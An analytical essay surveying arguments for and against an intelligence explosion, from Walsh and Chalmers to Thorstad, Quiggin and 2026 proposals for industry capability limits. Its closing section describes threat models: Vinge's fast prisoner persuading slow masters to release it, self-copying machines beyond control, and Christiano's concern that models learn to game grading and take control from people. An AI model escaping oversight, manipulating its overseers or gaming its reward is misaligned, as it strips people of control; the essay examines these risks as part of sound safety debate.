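In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the example of a faster-thinking dog to argue against the Singularity itself. The dog would still be unlikely to play chess, he argued, because intelligence also depends on things like years of experience and training. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that its intelligence would grow at a runaway pace, and he thought people might have to program much of it laboriously themselves.

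Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has tried the experiment. He argued that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a person's, so thousands of years of training might teach it a decent game of chess. He also compared the dog to Intel's 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a faster 286 could recognise speech only by running a program people have already written, and the dog lacks a suitable program. In earlier work that he quotes, Yampolskiy himself said that better hardware mostly speeds a system up, and that getting better at self-improvement takes new algorithms.

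A better reply to Walsh is that the machine in Kurzweil's argument has already reached human level, and extra time does far more for people than for dogs. Human brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years, yet in that time people went from cave paintings to quantum mechanics. A machine that could do a thousand years of human thinking in one year would produce a great deal of new insight. The dog argument is therefore strong only when the machine being sped up still lacks some human ability. This reply leaves open whether there are ideas that no amount of human thinking would reach.

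### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the possibilities their usual names in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains them as follows.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on problems that divide into parts.
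- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, as people can do things that other animals can't.

organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* includes his example of a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thought. Bostrom believed that any of these kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a fast mind might reach quality indirectly, by working out how to rewire itself.

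Companies and scientific fields already work a little like collective minds, and so do the teams of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI uses on mathematical problems. But adding more minds does not always produce proportionally better results. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that there may be a thousand times as many trained composers today as in Mozart's time, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. Others answered that earlier generations had already made the easiest discoveries, which would limit a machine collective too.

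David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguished two ways in which machines might race ahead. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, called one a speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years, and that human-level machines take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

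2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Speed would pass every finite level within four years if physics allowed it. The statistician I. J. Good described a different process, an intelligence explosion, in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines could become a million times faster without becoming any better at thinking, or each generation could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to build.

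In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered how a speed explosion would seem to the minds inside it. If a computer simulates a whole world, including its minds, and starts running a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer before each decision but learn less about the world between thoughts, so the available information limits how much speed improves their decisions. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of the scale. But he can't rule out that intelligence has a ceiling, as it does in noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can't improve by thinking faster.

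### Kurzweil's route

Kurzweil's main arguments that machines will surpass human level concern speed, memory and copying, so they support speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. His argument for quality superintelligence, a new kind of mind, is that more neocortex made humans different from other primates and that adding artificial neocortex would cause another such leap. That argument is therefore only as strong as the support for the threshold reply.

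He expects people to be part of this. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 we will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines. Chalmers and Hutter doubt that the biological part of such a mind would matter for long. A brain's speed is limited, so if a combined mind became a billion times more intelligent, nearly all of the increase would be in its artificial part. Kurzweil agrees that the artificial part would come to dominate, but he regards the result as still human. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on merging, because a machine doesn't need a person attached to it to become more capable.

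Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that an exponential curve has no special point. Wherever you stand on it, the future looks steep and the past looks flat, so the Singularity will always seem near. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the curve is smooth and that nothing becomes infinite. He compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can't easily see. He argued that a smooth curve can still have sudden effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 20 million, the curve looked the same but the change affected everyone.

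This is a good answer to the charge that he promised infinity. In giving it, he also concedes part of Kelly's case, because the date now depends on a judgement about how much change counts as a transformation, and the curve doesn't determine that. Someone falling through the event horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing special at that moment.

### Whether any mind could be above ours in kind

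David Deutsch accepts that machines can match people but denies that any mind could surpass us in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers. Just as a pocket computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can, he thinks a mind that can create new explanations at all can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Other minds could have more speed and memory, but people can use computers to gain both. On this view, no mind could exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a dog's, which can't create explanations.

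Yampolskiy also uses universality, but to defend the idea that human level is special. By the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can. This doesn't show that a person can understand any explanation, which is what Deutsch needs. A man in Searle's room could carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking by hand without understanding the ideas it produced. Deutsch has no proof that people can understand any explanation like the one he gave for running any program.

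Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion offers little protection against machines that think faster than we do. A chess player might understand every move that beat her after studying the game for a week, but she would still have lost. Deutsch's view also supports Kurzweil in one way. If there is no level above ours, a human-level machine needs only speed and memory to do anything that any mind can do, and Kurzweil expects computing to supply both.

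### Experiments take time

In a 2008 essay, Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism". A very clever machine might think of a cure for ageing in an afternoon, but testing it would still take a long time because people age slowly. Cell division, crop growth and clinical trials also take time, however intelligent the machine. Kelly concluded that superhuman AI would not bring a sudden leap in medicine or in most of science.

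Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned the idea into a simple model. A researcher has a list of hypotheses to test, and a fraction r of them would lead somewhere. With probability β the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a useful pick is

π = β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds 10.9% of the time and a brilliant one with β = 0.9 succeeds 90.1% of the time, so the brilliant researcher makes progress about eight times faster. Luuk also simulated a setting where every test took a hundred times longer. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly then needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick.

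Some of the model's conclusion is built into its assumptions that both researchers work from the same list and that each test takes them the same time. A better scientist also thinks of hypotheses that were not on the list, designs quicker experiments, or finds a way to do without experiments. AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures that used to take months of laboratory work to determine, but only because people had already done such work on many other proteins. Kelly's objection is strongest for medicine and weakest for mathematics and software, and Luuk agrees that purely digital work has much looser limits. AI research is mostly digital, but some of its experiments are slow too. Testing a new training method at full size can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

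François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* made a broader version of this argument, that a mind is only as capable as its surroundings allow. A child raised without human company doesn't grow up to do physics, and most people with exceptional test scores don't make exceptional discoveries. Chollet argued that what we think of as human intelligence is largely stored in books, tools and institutions, so no single mind, human or artificial, could improve itself very far. He also noted that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but he thought it had progressed at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

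He is probably right about a lone machine. But the AI systems of 2026 learned from human writings, use human tools and work in large groups, so they are not like a child raised in isolation. His point about science also supports a different conclusion from his own. If progress stays steady only because more and more scientists work on increasingly hard problems, a sudden millionfold increase in researchers should speed it up considerably, at least for a while.

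### Self-improvement when problems get harder

An intelligence explosion requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how it might fail. If a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... ≈ 1.21

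and improvement stops about 21% above where it started. Walsh makes the same point with gains that halve each time and never add up to more than a doubling.

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, but it passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. A system that improved like this would have no ceiling, but it would improve too slowly to count as an explosion.

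Walsh also doubted that doing a task well makes a system any better at learning. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but none had improved the training algorithm that produced it. Yampolskiy replied that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior in AI research. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently objected that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to perform to build something smarter than us, because otherwise people would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this argument would rule out predicting any invention before someone makes it. The history of neural networks also counts against her argument, because engineers trained machines that beat them at chess without being able to specify the operations that win.

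Experts and forecasters disagree about how far machines had closed this loop by late 2026. Sam Altman had said that we were already in the singularity. In July, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported experts' response that AI could not yet make itself smarter. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reported that by November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, partly because AI was automating more of AI research.

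The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue, and mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026.

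Rising difficulty does not settle the matter by itself, as an example shows. Suppose that an AI system works on its own design, and measure it by how much research it completes in a month. Its first doubling takes twelve months. Each later doubling needs k times as much research as the one before, but the system now works twice as fast, so doubling number n takes

12 × (k/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

| k | Second doubling | Ten doublings (a thousandfold) | After that |
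|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 3.8 years | No finite limit; everything happens within four years |
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 18 months | 113 years | Ever slower growth |

Improvement gets harder in every row, but it still leads to an explosion if k is below 2. If k is well above 2, it slows to a crawl. This is the same condition as in Kurzweil's equations for the growth of knowledge, where the outcome depended on whether the exponent a was above or below 1.

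Kelly's objection changes the first row. Suppose three months of each doubling are spent on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. Ten doublings then take 5.3 years, and no doubling can take less than three months. Growth no longer becomes infinite, but a thousandfold improvement in about five years would still be extraordinary.

Nobody knows k for AI research, but it is surprisingly low for chips, Thorstad's own example. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If doubling the transistors had also doubled the amount of research done, progress in chip design would have exploded long ago.

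More transistors don't bring proportionately more research, and this is Thorstad's better argument. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in fifty years, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing brought roughly steady gains in performance. Until machines could do research themselves, better machines could not drive their own further improvement. Chalmers's main example for the proportionality thesis is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than other people and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad finds little support in this example, which is a single case from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

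Thorstad is right that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not shown that the gains would continue for long. He also says it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, which is harder to justify. His evidence comes from research by people. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AIs doing research can double every few months if there are enough chips to run them.

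John Quiggin raises an economic problem rather than an engineering one. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), he wrote that his old review of Kurzweil had already sketched the analysis economists now needed. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he says the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases rise as the price falls. If it is 1, people buy twice as much computing when the price halves, so their spending stays the same. It has stayed close to 1 for decades, so computing grew enormously while its share of the economy hardly changed. Quiggin describes two possible futures, one in which superintelligent agents take over the economy and another in which AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves most others alone. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" but says that no one can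 tell for sure.

His argument helps explain why a billionfold improvement in computing need not transform life a billionfold. It is less useful for predicting what machines will be able to do, because past demand was for computers that people had to operate. If machines could replace workers in most jobs, demand for them would depend on the price of labour, and past elasticity would be a poor guide to it.

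### Measuring how far ahead machines are

This theoretical question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should get ahead of people. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the loss.

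OpenAI measures loss on its private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. This small drop accompanied the change from a chatbot that made mistakes in school arithmetic to a system that could do research.

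On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked all the leading companies to agree on limits. Each company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing a limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match its makers' goals, might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They worry about quality superintelligence, which Deutsch thinks is impossible.

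Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI improved o1 with reinforcement learning after it had learned to predict text. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

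Kaplan's example is strong evidence that the measure is incomplete, since two models with the same score differed so much. Perplexity is also an odd way to compare machines with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, though people were still better at nearly everything else. A cap on perplexity can still roughly limit the size of training runs, but it can't show how far a machine is above us. A defender of the missing-method version would add that it can't detect a new method that works without improving prediction.

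### What the objections imply for catastrophic risk

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar after a conference in 1998. Kurzweil said that people would merge with robots, and Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil persuaded him that they might arrive soon. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy drew a much darker conclusion than Kurzweil. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

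Searle's argument gives no reason to dismiss that fear. A machine that understands nothing in his sense can still break into a power grid or design a virus, just as Deep Blue could beat Kasparov. If Searle is right, a future in which machines replaced people would be even worse than it sounds, because nobody would be left to experience anything. The other in-principle arguments do imply limits on performance, so they are more reassuring if true. Vinge thought that if Penrose was right, we might get very powerful hardware and never a Singularity. But the limits would have to rule out the abilities a machine needs to do harm, and a machine that can't see the truth of some statement about arithmetic may still have those abilities.

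The missing-method version implies more time, though not necessarily more safety. Vinge expected the software to be difficult and concluded that it would arrive only when computers were already considerably more powerful than brains, which now looks likely. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the AI chips sold in a single quarter can already match millions of brains. If somebody found the missing method tomorrow and it ran efficiently on those chips, the world could go from no human-level machines to millions very quickly. A method that arrived in small steps would give people more warning.

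Another risk is that a company could train a dangerous system before it knew such a system was possible. If the threshold reply is right and new abilities can appear when a network grows, tests on a smaller model may not reveal what a larger one can do.

Doubts about an intelligence explosion are more comforting, because slow progress gives people time to notice and correct problems, but a disaster doesn't require god-like intelligence. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to plan for every half minute outside, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk the masters into opening the door. The prisoner needs only speed, so the dog argument doesn't rule out such an escape. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions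 of AI safety should focus on the explosion. Luuk reaches a similar view from his model. A moderately intelligent system could cause a catastrophe if someone gave it access to the wrong equipment, so he would restrict what AI systems are allowed to do and know before restricting how intelligent they are.

Some people have thought it riskier not to build such machines. Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But he said such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

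Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, doubts that this condition will hold. He has long warned of a substantial risk that AI systems will take control away from people. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they may learn to game the grading. A model could do that without being conscious or far more intelligent than its graders.
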